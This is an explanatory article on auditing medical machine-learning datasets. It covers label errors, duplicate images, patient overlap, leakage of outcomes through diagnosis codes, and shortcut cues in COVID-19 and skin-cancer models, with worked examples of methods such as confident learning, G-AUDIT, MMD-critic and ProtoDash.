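With 50 images per label, a figure of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The emphysema result is too low for chance to explain. In 86% of these images, the report referred to subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin, rather than to the lung disease.

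Although 90% of the pneumothorax labels were true, 80% of the positive images showed a chest drain, which is the treatment, and the lung often no longer looked collapsed. Among the images without a drain, only 60% of the labels were true. A hospital would most want a model to find these untreated patients.

Better software would not fix all of this, because a report does not list everything the image shows. A radiologist may write only "no change compared to previous", or leave out a finding that doesn't matter to the doctor who ordered the X-ray. Oakden-Rayner points out that a test set with the same faulty labels hides the problem, since a model that reproduces the errors gets a good score. He recommends that experts label a separate test set by looking at the images.

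He inspected the images alone, at reduced quality and without clinical information. He checked only whether positive labels were correct, so the figures don't measure how many diseases the labels missed.

### When no single label is right

Other readers might have reached different figures. In *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise*, three physicians each checked 100 labels from the same collection and judged 65%, 75% and 84% of them correct. A radiologist also read 200 of its images twice, and the two readings agreed on 92%. For 200 images from CheXpert, another large X-ray collection, the two readings agreed on only 56%.

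In *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026) argue that medical cases often have no objectively correct label, because many diagnostic categories are vague or provisional. They recommend using several experts and recording the uncertainty. For example, if three of five doctors diagnose sepsis, the developers could store 60% instead of "yes".

Labelling data by a majority vote of experts reduces errors if the experts make different mistakes, but it doesn't correct mistakes they share. Three doctors who are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, produce a correct majority 97% of the time. *Analysis of the ISIC image datasets* (Cassidy, Kendrick and colleagues, 2022) describes a study by Hekler of skin-cancer models trained on dermatologists' majority decisions. Accuracy was 75% against the dermatologists' labels but 64% against biopsy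 results, so the models had apparently learned some of the doctors' errors. The study was small, with 804 images, and included only lesions suspicious enough to biopsy, which are hard to classify.

### Using a model to find suspect labels

Experts rarely have time to check every label. Confident learning, a method that Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) set out in *Confident Learning*, uses a model's own predictions to pick out the labels most likely to be wrong. It works as follows:

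1. Divide the records into, say, five parts. Train a model on four and predict the fifth, and repeat until every record has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
2. For each label, calculate the average probability that the model gives to that label among the records that have it. In the sepsis example, this might be 30% for "sepsis" and 96% for "no sepsis".
3. Flag a record if the probability of the *other* label reaches that label's average. A stay labelled "sepsis" with a predicted risk of 3% is suspect, because its 97% probability of "no sepsis" is above 96%. A stay labelled "no sepsis" with a risk of 40% is suspect too.
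4. Count the flagged records to estimate how common each kind of error is, then remove them and retrain.

The separate averages matter when an outcome is rare. A true sepsis case with a predicted risk of 20% is not flagged as possibly mislabelled, whereas a simple cut-off of 50% would flag it and probably most of the other true cases.

The method assumes that the chance of a labelling error depends only on the true class. The emphysema labels badly violate this assumption. A model trained on them would probably learn to label air under the skin as emphysema, and would then predict the same wrong labels with high confidence.

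A test outside medicine shows how much confident learning can miss. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), reviewers checked the labels of 40,000 scanned documents and found that 11.8% were wrong or doubtful. Confident learning estimated 2% to 6%, and with its default settings it found less than a quarter of the wrong or doubtful labels. It was more useful for deciding which pages to check first. Of the pages it marked as most suspicious, 34.5% to 40% had a wrong label, about three times the rate in a random sample.

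In *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) also found that confident learning missed many label errors in medical images. Their alternative uses the network's internal description of each image just before the final prediction, because the last layers are more likely to have memorised wrong labels. It models how these descriptions vary within each class and flags an image that fits the other class much better than the class it is labelled with.

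### Copies of the same image

Duplicates often arise when people combine or reissue collections. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) released a set of skin photographs for a competition every year from 2016 to 2020, reusing many older images. Cassidy and colleagues removed 14,310 duplicates from the 71,372 training images. The duplicates included all 10,015 training images from 2018, which had reappeared in later years.

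Some training sets contained copies of test images. The 2019 training set included smaller versions of 594 of the 600 images in the 2017 test set. A researcher who trained a model on the 2019 images and tested it on the 2017 ones would have tested it almost entirely on photographs that were also in its training data. Cassidy and colleagues surveyed 35 prominent papers and found that 22 used more than one dataset, but only 5 of the 35 mentioned removing duplicates.

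Other copies come from simple mistakes. According to *A patient-centric dataset of images and metadata for identifying melanomas*, a clerical error put 425 identical images into the 2020 set. The dataset's developers left them in to match the version used in the competition, and published a list of them. Privacy measures can also hide duplicates. *Reengineering Workflow for Curation of DICOM Datasets* describes how two organisations may each remove the identifying details from the same patient's scans, which then appear to come from two people.

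Exact copies are easy to find by computing a short code, called a hash, from each image's pixels and looking for matches. Resizing an image changes its hash, so this method misses resized copies. Cassidy and colleagues found smaller versions of images through their file names, then ran four measures of visual similarity on random selections of images for 72 hours each. The four measures produced only false matches.

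### The same patient in training and test

Even after duplicate images are removed, photographs of the same patient can end up in both the training and test sets. The cleaned and balanced ISIC collection, listed in the ISIC Archive as *ISIC Balanced*, has 9,810 images but only 1,513 identified patients. Photographs of one person share skin tone, lighting and often the diagnosis, so a model may do well on a test image by recognising the patient.

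Bui and colleagues audited an extreme case of this, an X-ray dataset in which someone had copied the same labels and the same 11 values, such as age and heart rate, to all of a patient's X-rays. Only 152 combinations of values belonged to more than one patient, so the values worked almost like an ID number. Models that used only these values had an AUROC of 0.960 when the researchers split the data by X-ray, but 0.592 when they kept each patient's X-rays together.

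They also built a lookup table that learns nothing about disease. It searches the training set for a record with the same 11 values and copies its label. The table below uses F2, a score from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to finding true cases than to avoiding false alarms.

| Split | Trained models | Lookup table | Always answering "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| By X-ray | 0.791 | 0.788 | 0.282 |
| By patient | 0.280 | 0.286 | 0.282 |

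The faulty split also changed which algorithm looked best. Large combinations of decision trees, which can memorise exact values, did far better than logistic regression when the split was by X-ray, but slightly worse when it was by patient.

Patient overlap does less harm when the labels vary from one image to the next. With labels taken from each X-ray's own report, splitting by X-ray raised the F2 score only from 0.373 to 0.394. But developers can't easily predict the size of the effect, so splitting by patient is still safer.

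Removing duplicates from a test set may not show whether they helped the model. *From benchmark to user* audited a model that finds problems in photographs of the mouth, and found that 17.3% of the test images had a near-copy in the training set. Removing these images from the test changed the score only from 0.7709 to 0.7719. The model scored lower on them than on the other images, at 0.6602, but they also contained more things to detect, so they were probably harder. The copies could still have helped the model with these images, and testing that would require retraining it without the copies.

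### Diagnosis codes that give away the outcome

Hospitals finalise diagnosis codes after the patient leaves, mainly for billing. If a file lists these codes next to the patient's first blood tests, both appear to have been available on the first day. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, give the example of a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock, has a cardiac arrest and dies. Only the abdominal pain is known on the first day, so a model that receives all the codes is using information that became available later.

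They tested how well the codes alone predict death in hospital, using 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients in MIMIC-IV. The patient died in 2.0% of these admissions. Models that used only the codes, with no vital signs, laboratory values or drugs, predicted these deaths with an AUROC between 0.971 and 0.976, which was better than published models that used much more of the record.

Among the most influential codes in the logistic regression, cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, brain death by 113 and palliative care by 98. Predicting death from a brain death code doesn't help a doctor who already knows the patient is brain-dead.

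The researchers then reviewed 100 much-cited prediction studies based on MIMIC. Of the 92 that predicted something within the same hospital stay, 37 (40%) used that stay's codes as inputs, despite warnings in the documentation of both MIMIC databases. The review doesn't show how much the codes inflated each study's results, and they may help less in predicting outcomes other than death. But readers can't rely on any of the 37 studies' results to estimate how well a model would perform in clinical use.

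Developers sometimes try to solve this with "present on admission" flags, which mark the conditions a patient already had on arrival. *Using structured pathology data to predict hospital-wide mortality at admission* recommends these flags and excludes codes for palliative care and do-not-resuscitate orders. Ramadan and colleagues object that staff add the flags after assigning the codes. A flag can therefore show that a patient had cancer on arrival, but not that anyone knew about the cancer at the time.

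They recommend choosing the moment of prediction first, then using only data the system had stored by then. Codes from earlier stays are usually safe and can be very useful. In the X-ray data, with patients kept apart and labels matched to the right stay, Bui and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.741 from age and earlier diagnoses, compared with 0.579 from the original 11 values.

### Other entries from the future

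Inputs other than diagnosis codes can also give a model hindsight. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports that the same team's earlier model, which predicted death from the first 48 hours of intensive care, had received the total length of the stay, which nobody knows until the patient leaves or dies. The team removed that input and replaced all its earlier results.

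A missing entry can leak the outcome too. *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations* (2017) describes a model that predicted whether a hospital would admit a patient. Adding diagnoses improved the predictions sharply, but doctors decided on admission when they made the final diagnosis, so by then there was little left to predict. The largest group of patients had the diagnosis "unspecified", and about 80% of them were admitted. An old policy had let doctors skip the diagnosis if they admitted the patient.

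Labels can also come from the wrong hospital stay. In the X-ray dataset, only 36% of the images had labels from their own stay, while 32% had labels from an earlier stay and 32% from a later one. An image of a healthy lung might therefore be labelled with pneumonia that began years later.

In some studies, the inputs and the label come from the same moment, so the model does not predict a future outcome. Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026), in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, reviewed 169 studies of kidney disease. In 122, the task was to recognise disease already present, and only 46 clearly predicted a later outcome. Recognising current disease can be useful, but a high score is less impressive if the inputs include creatinine, because doctors use creatinine to define the disease.

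Some mistimed entries have little effect on a model. In *TWICE* (2026), a study of intensive care records, about 10% of clinical notes were timestamped before they were created. Correcting this changed the average AUROC of a simple model from 0.8444 to 0.8434. The model received only the type of each note, not its text, so a note that appeared too early revealed little.

Developers can look for mistimed entries by plotting when staff stored each entry against the times of the prediction and the outcome. They can also question any variable that predicts the outcome almost perfectly.

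### How well does automated cleaning work?

*Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2023) presents SelfClean, which searches image collections for duplicates, wrong labels and images that don't belong. It trains a network on the images without their labels. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images are close together. The closest pairs are probably duplicates, and isolated images may not belong.

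For labels, SelfClean compares the distance d₁ to the nearest image with the same label and the distance d₂ to the nearest image with a different one:

score = d₂² / (d₁² + d₂²)

A low score is suspicious. If an image labelled "melanoma" is 0.4 from the nearest other melanoma but 0.1 from a harmless mole, its score is 0.01 / 0.17, or about 0.06.

The researchers tested this by adding faults to clean collections. Among skin photographs, SelfClean ranked altered copies above other pairs almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. For wrong labels, the AUROC was 0.99 on X-rays labelled by body part but only 0.71 on skin photographs labelled as malignant or benign. A melanoma can look very like a mole, so the two are harder to tell apart than a hand and a chest. The method is therefore weakest on diagnoses that doctors also find difficult, where wrong labels are most likely.

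SelfClean estimated that near-duplicates made up 5.4% of the ISIC images from 2019 and 14.8% of Fitzpatrick17k, a set of skin photographs gathered from websites. The researchers then removed the suspected faults and measured the change in F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms. They tested two simple models, a linear one and one that copies the diagnosis of the most similar training images.

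| Skin dataset | Model | Change after cleaning the test set | Further change after cleaning the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick17k | Most similar images | −4.1 points | +0.1 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Linear | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| DDI | Most similar images | +1.2 | 0.0 |
| DDI | Linear | +1.0 | −0.7 |
| HAM10000 | Most similar images | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| HAM10000 | Linear | +0.1 | −0.1 |

Cleaning these datasets mostly changed the measured performance and hardly improved the models. The largest drop in measured performance was on the collection with the most duplicates, for the model that benefits most from having a copy in its training data.

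Correcting labels can help more. In *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (2026), researchers introduced wrong labels into a set of retinal photographs, then used software to flag suspect labels for people to review. Accuracy rose from 95.93% to 96.50%, close to the 96.57% with the original labels. In one example from Chaudhry and colleagues, further training on corrected labels reduced test errors by 33.8%. The benefit depends on how many labels are wrong and whether the errors follow a pattern the model can learn.

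### When cleaning removes real patients

A rare case can look like an error. Some people with sepsis, especially older ones, have no fever. If only 5 of the 100 sepsis patients are like this, a model may give them a risk of 3%, and confident learning would then flag their correct labels as mistakes. Deleting these records would make the model even less likely to recognise sepsis in such patients. Deleting them from the test set as well would raise the model's score and hide this failure.

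False alarms of this kind are common. In the study of scanned documents, the simplest rule flagged every page whose label differed from the model's prediction. Depending on the model, between 47% and 62% of the flagged labels were correct.

Gröger and colleagues warn that SelfClean may flag images of rare diseases, or several photographs that doctors took to follow one lesion over time. They advise against automatically deleting flagged images from a test set, and against changing its labels at all. A later paper, *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks*, had several dermatologists check the images SelfClean flagged in six skin-image collections. The researchers removed the confirmed duplicates and irrelevant images, but only estimated the share of wrong labels. They published the revised file lists, so others can check which patients' images were removed.

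## Can a data audit reveal cues that a model should not use?

A model may learn a shortcut even when the labels are correct and no patient appears in both the training and test sets. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the dataset but has no stable medical link to the disease, such as doctors' ink marks in photographs of suspicious moles. The Jerusalem Post reported in August 2026, in *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, that one skin-cancer model produced 40% more false positives on images with such marks.

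### How a shortcut arises

A shortcut can arise only if some attribute of the records, such as the hospital or the scanner, correlates with the label and the model can detect that attribute in its input. ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) gives the example of skin photographs from two clinics. One clinic mainly treated patients at high risk of skin cancer, and the other was a general practice with far fewer cancers. The clinics used different cameras, and one clinic regularly included a ruler in the picture.

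Suppose each clinic supplies 1,000 photographs, and cancer appears in 400 from the specialist clinic and 100 from the general one. A model that recognises only the camera would assign a higher risk to every photograph from the specialist clinic, which supplied 80% of the cancers (400 of 500) and 40% of the harmless spots (600 of 1,500). For a yes/no cue, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between these shares, or 0.70 here. Within either clinic, the model would score 0.5 because every photograph would get the same risk. A test set drawn from both clinics would not reveal the shortcut, because the camera would be correlated with the diagnosis there too.

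### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

In 2020, many research groups published models that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noticed in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that several of these groups had taken their COVID-19 images from one source and their other images from another. A model can then use any difference between the sources to tell the patients apart. For example, if the images without COVID-19 came from a children's hospital, a model could find the COVID-19 patients just by recognising adult chests.

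The researchers rebuilt a dataset of this kind. The images without COVID-19 came from ChestX-ray14, a collection from a single US hospital, and the 408 COVID-19 images came from scientific publications and websites. For comparison, they assembled a second dataset from the Valencia region of Spain, with 96,270 images from one hospital and 1,596 images of COVID-19 patients from several hospitals nearby. They trained models on each dataset and tested them on both.

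*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) reports that the models had an AUROC of about 0.99 on new images from the sources they were trained on. On images from the other dataset, the AUROC was 0.76 for one training set and 0.70 for the other, so the models lost roughly half of their advantage over chance. Nine other network designs showed a similar drop.

The researchers had expected fewer shortcuts in the Spanish data. DeGrave's description of the datasets shows one likely cause of the drop. X-rays can pass through the chest from front to back or from back to front. The front-to-back view made up 58.1% of the Spanish COVID-19 images but only 4.7% of the other Spanish images, so predicting COVID-19 from the view alone would give an AUROC of about 0.77. In the first dataset, the shares were 26% and 40%, and the same rule would do slightly worse than chance. Counting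 the views in each group would have revealed this difference before any model was trained.

To see which cues the models used, DeGrave and colleagues made heat maps. These highlighted the lungs in some images, but also the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, the edges of the image, and arrows printed in journal figures. The researchers then edited the images:

- They swapped the side markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the first image and rose about a million-fold for the second.
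- They moved the shoulders in an image without COVID-19 to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 images. The predicted odds rose about 700-fold.

In each case, at most 4 of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect. These are single examples, so they show that a model can react strongly to such cues but not how often it does.

The drop in performance remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. Without that restriction, the drop could have been due to the disease being less visible in the Spanish X-rays. Journals tend to print X-rays with obvious signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and included patients whose lungs looked normal.

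Testing at an outside hospital can miss shortcuts that work in both places. Networks could recognise the direction of the X-ray and the patient's sex at new hospitals too, and the patients' position differed in a similar way in both datasets. Some of the remaining performance may therefore come from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance reflected the disease. This is plausible, but they did not measure that share directly.

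Models in this field had serious problems besides shortcuts. Roberts and colleagues reviewed models for chest X-rays and CT scans in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020). According to *The Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Imaging of COVID-19 Patients*, they found none robust and reproducible enough for routine clinical use, because of biased datasets, poor data integration and insufficient validation. The models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave judged, in an article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), that clinical use of the models his team studied was "rare or nonexistent", partly because hospitals usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

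Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the researchers' main remedy is for each hospital to supply images both with and without the disease. This isn't enough by itself. Both skin clinics supplied images of cancers and harmless spots, but in such different proportions that the camera was still a useful cue.

### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

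A shortcut can also arise within one hospital. Oakden-Rayner saw a chest drain in 80% of the ChestX-ray14 images labelled with pneumothorax. If 5% of the other images showed a drain, a model that detected only drains would have an AUROC of 0.875, but it would do no better than chance among patients without a drain.

Real models show a similar weakness. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports that performance was far worse on patients without a drain than the overall result suggested.

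Chest drains may also explain some of the performance gaps between women and men that the mix of patients in the training data could not explain. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) notes that the share of patients with a drain differed by sex in two X-ray collections. In one of them, CheXpert, a model detected pneumothorax significantly better in one sex than in the other. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers balanced the data by chest drain. A small gap may remain, but an audit that looked only at sex would have missed an important cause.

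### Two measures of risk

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method for finding such cues before training. The method, from a team at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, scores each recorded attribute on two measures.

Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label. The researchers calculate it as mutual information:

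utility = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y, and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute A is known. With two possible labels, the uncertainty is 1 bit when they are equally common and 0 when the label is already known. In the example of the two clinics, a quarter of all photographs show cancer, so the uncertainty is 0.81 bits. Knowing the clinic reduces this to 0.72 bits on average, so the clinic has a utility of 0.09 bits. G-AUDIT also corrects for chance and rescales the result so that an attribute identical to the label scores 1.

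Detectability is how well a network can predict the attribute from the input, such as the clinic from the photograph. To measure it, the researchers train networks to make this prediction. As in confident learning, each prediction comes from a network that was not trained on that photograph. They then calculate the mutual information between the predicted and true clinics.

This calculation has to control for the diagnosis. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) showed why in *Data AUDIT*, an earlier version of the method. They assigned an invented tag to some skin images, more often when the spot was malignant, and left the images themselves unchanged. Networks predicted the tag well above chance, because they could recognise malignant spots and guess that those were more likely to be tagged. When the researchers controlled for the diagnosis, detectability was indistinguishable from zero.

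The same correction can cause errors when the inputs cause the label, as when a patient's condition leads to death. Among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had a serious disease. Looking only at deaths would therefore make injuries and disease seem related even if they were independent. Drenkow and colleagues leave out the correction in such cases, so someone has to know whether the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs.

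Pavlak and colleagues also tested the method on cues they had planted, such as image compression. It detected 32 of the 36 combinations of cue and strength. The four it missed all involved very mild compression, which had practically no effect on the models. Among cues with equal utility, the more detectable ones generally did more harm when the researchers reversed their link to the diagnosis. This is good evidence that utility and detectability can identify cues that models can exploit, at least among cues that somebody has listed.

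### What the audit found in skin images and hospital records

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to the 2019 ISIC training set of 25,331 skin images, leaving out images with a missing attribute. Each image was labeled malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
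| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

An image's height has nothing to do with cancer, but it can indicate which camera or clinic the image came from. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions before the audit, but a network could still predict the original height. Removing an attribute from the file or standardising it therefore doesn't necessarily remove its traces from the image.

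A utility as low as 0.05 is not a reason to ignore a cue. To estimate how much such a cue could affect a model, the researchers added an artificial mark to the images, with about the same utility as these attributes, and trained a model on them. They then tested the model on images where the mark appeared only on benign spots. Its AUROC was about 0.2 lower than on images marked as in training. This is a worst case, because few hospitals would have a camera that reversed the pattern so completely.

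Skin colour had a utility of zero, meaning that it did not help to predict the diagnosis in this dataset. This does not show that a model would work equally well on light and dark skin, because neither measure captures how rare a group is.

The team also audited 5,201 passages from doctors' notes, labelled for whether they contained stigmatising language about the patient. In two of the three tasks, medical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. But all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. A model that recognised only the specialty could therefore still treat patients differently by sex or race.

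In intensive care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values. The file marked a missing temperature with a negative number, which any model could recognise. G-AUDIT can therefore flag clinicians' ordering habits that make missing values informative, but it can't determine whether those habits will last.

### Cues that nobody recorded

This kind of audit needs a list of attributes. Drenkow and colleagues' claim that their method would have automatically detected known shortcuts such as chest drains seems too strong, because someone would first have had to record which images show a drain. *Slicing Through Bias* reports that such annotations were not available for ChestX-ray14 images without pneumothorax. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) likewise objects that splitting data by recorded categories can't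 reveal unrecorded differences in the image signal.

A recorded attribute sometimes stands in for an unrecorded one, as image height does for the camera. Auditors can also measure some cues directly. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each detect one kind of cue, such as sharpness. If such a network can distinguish images with COVID-19 from those without, the cue is correlated with the label. The researchers found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open collection made by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. DeGrave and colleagues had combined Spanish COVID-19 images from one of those three, BIMCV, with X-rays from another hospital and period, and found that the two groups differed in markers and positioning. A finding of no shortcuts therefore applies only to the cues and the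 combination of images tested.

DeGrave and colleagues also looked for differences between the collections without first listing what to check. They averaged all the images in each collection, which made the typical side markers and bright or dark edges visible. They then trained networks to turn images without COVID-19 into convincing images with it, and the reverse. The networks changed the lungs, as they should, but also the markers and edges. This method can reveal a cue that nobody had thought of, but each network took about a week to train and a person still had to interpret the changes.

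Scoring attributes one at a time can also miss a cue that depends on two attributes together. Suppose one clinic uses camera A for suspicious moles and camera B for the rest, and another clinic of the same size does the opposite. If each clinic has equal numbers of cancers and harmless moles, neither the camera nor the clinic predicts the diagnosis alone, but together they do. An auditor could find the cue by scoring pairs of attributes, but this takes more records and produces more chance findings.

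### Detectable cues that a model may not use

High scores on both measures show that a shortcut is available, but a model may not use it. To check which attributes a trained skin-cancer model had retained, Drenkow and colleagues kept most of the network fixed and trained a new last layer to predict each one. The new layer predicted the patient's sex fairly well (F1 score 0.768) although sex had almost no utility, which shows that a network can retain information that would hardly help its predictions.

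Methods that search a model's internal representations for shortcuts can raise false alarms too. *ShortKit-ML* compared 12 of them on artificial data. Three reported a shortcut when there was none, and requiring at least seven to agree removed these false alarms. But when the shortcut was weak, only five methods detected it, so this rule would have missed it. Editing the cue, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the side markers, tests more directly whether a model uses it.

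### When the association is medically real

G-AUDIT can't distinguish a shortcut from a genuine risk factor, and Drenkow and colleagues leave that judgement to medical experts. Pavlak and colleagues made such a judgement for HAM10000, a collection of skin images from two sites. They set aside age, sex and place on the body as clinically relevant, and ranked the source of the image as the greatest concern, followed by skin colour, rulers and ink marks.

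Whether a model should use a cue can depend on when the hospital runs the model. In the intensive care data, ventilator use and drugs that raise blood pressure were highly detectable. Doctors give these treatments to very ill patients, so they are reasonable inputs for a model that runs after the first day to estimate the risk of death. A model meant to run on arrival could not use them, because doctors would not have started the treatments yet.

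Auditors can also miss a fault in the data if they set aside an association because it involves a genuine risk factor. Skin cancer is more common in older people, but if the specialist clinic also sees older patients, its photographs will make the link with age look stronger than it is. Suppose that in the general population people over 70 have three times the risk of younger people, but in the dataset they have ten times the risk. A model trained on these data would exaggerate the effect of age. Auditors could catch this by comparing the size of the association with figures from outside the dataset.

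## How can thousands of records be summarised in a few?

Suppose six patients have lactate levels of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 and 11.0 mmol/L. The mean is 3.5, which is higher than five of the levels and far below the sixth. Averages over several columns can describe a patient who could not exist. If half of a hospital's sepsis patients were 30-year-old women who had just given birth and half were 80-year-old men with pneumonia, the average patient would be 55 and half female. A clinician would learn more from one real record from each group.

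A prototype is a record that is typical of a dataset. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) describes a simple way to find prototypes called k-medoids clustering, which divides the records into a chosen number of groups and returns the most central record of each. A reader who sees only these records may assume that all the others resemble them, so it helps to add some criticisms, which are records that the prototypes represent badly.

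### Prototypes and criticisms

In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) present MMD-critic, which finds both prototypes and criticisms. It needs no trained model, so *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) calls it a "before the model" method.

MMD-critic starts with a kernel, a formula that turns the distance between two records into a similarity. A common choice gives 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For the lactate levels, we can use:

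k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)² / 4)

Two levels 0.5 apart then have a similarity of 0.94, two levels 2 apart have a similarity of 0.37, and the level 11.0 has a similarity of practically 0 to all the others.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how badly a set of prototypes represents the data. For n records x and m prototypes z, its square is:

MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

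The first term is the average similarity among the records, which doesn't depend on the choice of prototypes. The second rewards prototypes that resemble many records. The third penalises prototypes that resemble each other, since two nearly identical examples waste space. If every record were a prototype, MMD² would be 0.

Checking every possible set of prototypes would take far too long for a large dataset, so MMD-critic builds the set one record at a time:

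1. Try each record as the only prototype and keep the one with the lowest MMD².
2. Try adding each remaining record, keep the best one, and repeat until there are as many prototypes as the user asked for.
3. Calculate the witness function for every other record. This is the record's average similarity to the whole dataset minus its average similarity to the prototypes.
4. Choose criticisms for which the witness function is far from 0 in either direction, with a bonus for criticisms that differ from one another.

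In the lactate example, the average similarity among the six records is 0.59. The level 2.0 has an average similarity of 0.74 to all six, so MMD² is 0.59 − 2 × 0.74 + 1 = 0.11, the lowest value for any single prototype. The table shows the witness function for this choice, calculated from unrounded values.

| Lactate | Average similarity to all six | Similarity to the prototype | Witness function |
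|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.61 | 0.78 | −0.17 |
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.94 | −0.23 |
| 2.0 (prototype) | 0.74 | 1.00 | −0.26 |
| 2.5 | 0.70 | 0.94 | −0.23 |
| 3.0 | 0.61 | 0.78 | −0.17 |
| 11.0 | 0.17 | 0.00 | +0.17 |

The witness function is positive only for the patient at 11.0, whom the prototype misses. Where it is negative, the prototype makes patients look more common than they are.

MMD-critic ignores the sign. Its first criticism would therefore be 1.5 or 2.5, because 0.23 is larger than 0.17, even though both patients are close to the prototype. The bonus for variety then makes 11.0 the second criticism; without it, the second would be the other of the two ordinary patients. Someone looking for overlooked patients should therefore check the sign as well.

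Building the set one record at a time doesn't always give the best set. In slides with the same title as the paper, Jitkrittum (2017) gives a guarantee that the score MMD-critic maximises (the first term of the formula minus MMD²) reaches at least 63% of the best possible value. But the proof requires different records to have almost no similarity. For six records, the limit is 1/273, but neighbouring lactate levels have a similarity of 0.94, so the guarantee doesn't cover this example, in which adding any second prototype makes MMD² worse.

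### Do criticisms help people?

Kim and colleagues used photographs of animals to test the method on people. Each question showed six groups from one species, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and the participant had to assign a new photograph to one of them. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time. Participants saw all the images of each group in one condition and a smaller selection, always the same size, in the other three.

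| Images shown | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random selection | 55% | 1.31 |
| All images | 56% | 1.86 |

Prototypes helped people more than a random selection did, and adding criticisms seemed to help further but took more time. But there were only three or four participants, as Jitkrittum points out, so the difference between 87.5% and 75% could easily be due to chance.

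The reviewers for NIPS (2016), the conference that published the paper, also objected that Kim and colleagues did not compare their criticisms with randomly chosen ones or with the results of existing methods for finding outliers. Without these comparisons, even a larger study would not have shown that the witness function chooses better than a simpler rule. The study's task of sorting foxes also does not show how well a clinician would understand a dataset of hospital stays.

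### Adding weights

MMD-critic gives every prototype the same weight. If 2.0 and 11.0 were both prototypes, the summary would suggest that half of the patients have extreme lactate levels, and MMD² would rise from 0.11 to 0.18.

*ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) solves this by giving each prototype a weight of zero or more. At each step, it adds the record that the current prototypes underrepresent most, the one with the highest signed witness value, and then recalculates all the weights. In the lactate example, it would choose 2.0 first and 11.0 second, with weights of 0.74 and 0.17, which lowers MMD² to 0.014. The first weight is 4.4 times the second, close to the true ratio of five ordinary patients to one extreme one.

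ProtoDash can also choose prototypes from one dataset to represent another. A hospital could use this to find the patients in a model's training set who best represent its own patients. If even those match the hospital's patients poorly, that would be a warning about using the model there.

Gurumoorthy and colleagues applied ProtoDash to 40 health questionnaires from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, covering topics such as alcohol, diet and depression. They chose ten prototypes from each questionnaire and measured how well these represented the other 39. A public health expert wanted to know which questionnaires mattered most, so that people might have fewer to fill in. ProtoDash's ten highest-ranked questionnaires overlapped more with the expert's list than the competing methods' did.

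The early childhood questionnaire best represented the income questionnaire. The researchers take this to mean that early childhood "most affects" income, and cite a study of social mobility in support. That claim is too strong, because MMD measures only whether two sets of answers have similar distributions. The method also requires both datasets to have the same features. Questionnaires on different topics normally don't, so the ranking probably depends on how the researchers matched the questions.

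### Small sets for fitting a model

Developers also shrink datasets to save storage and computing time. In that case, they want fewer records that produce nearly the same model, even if people can't read them.

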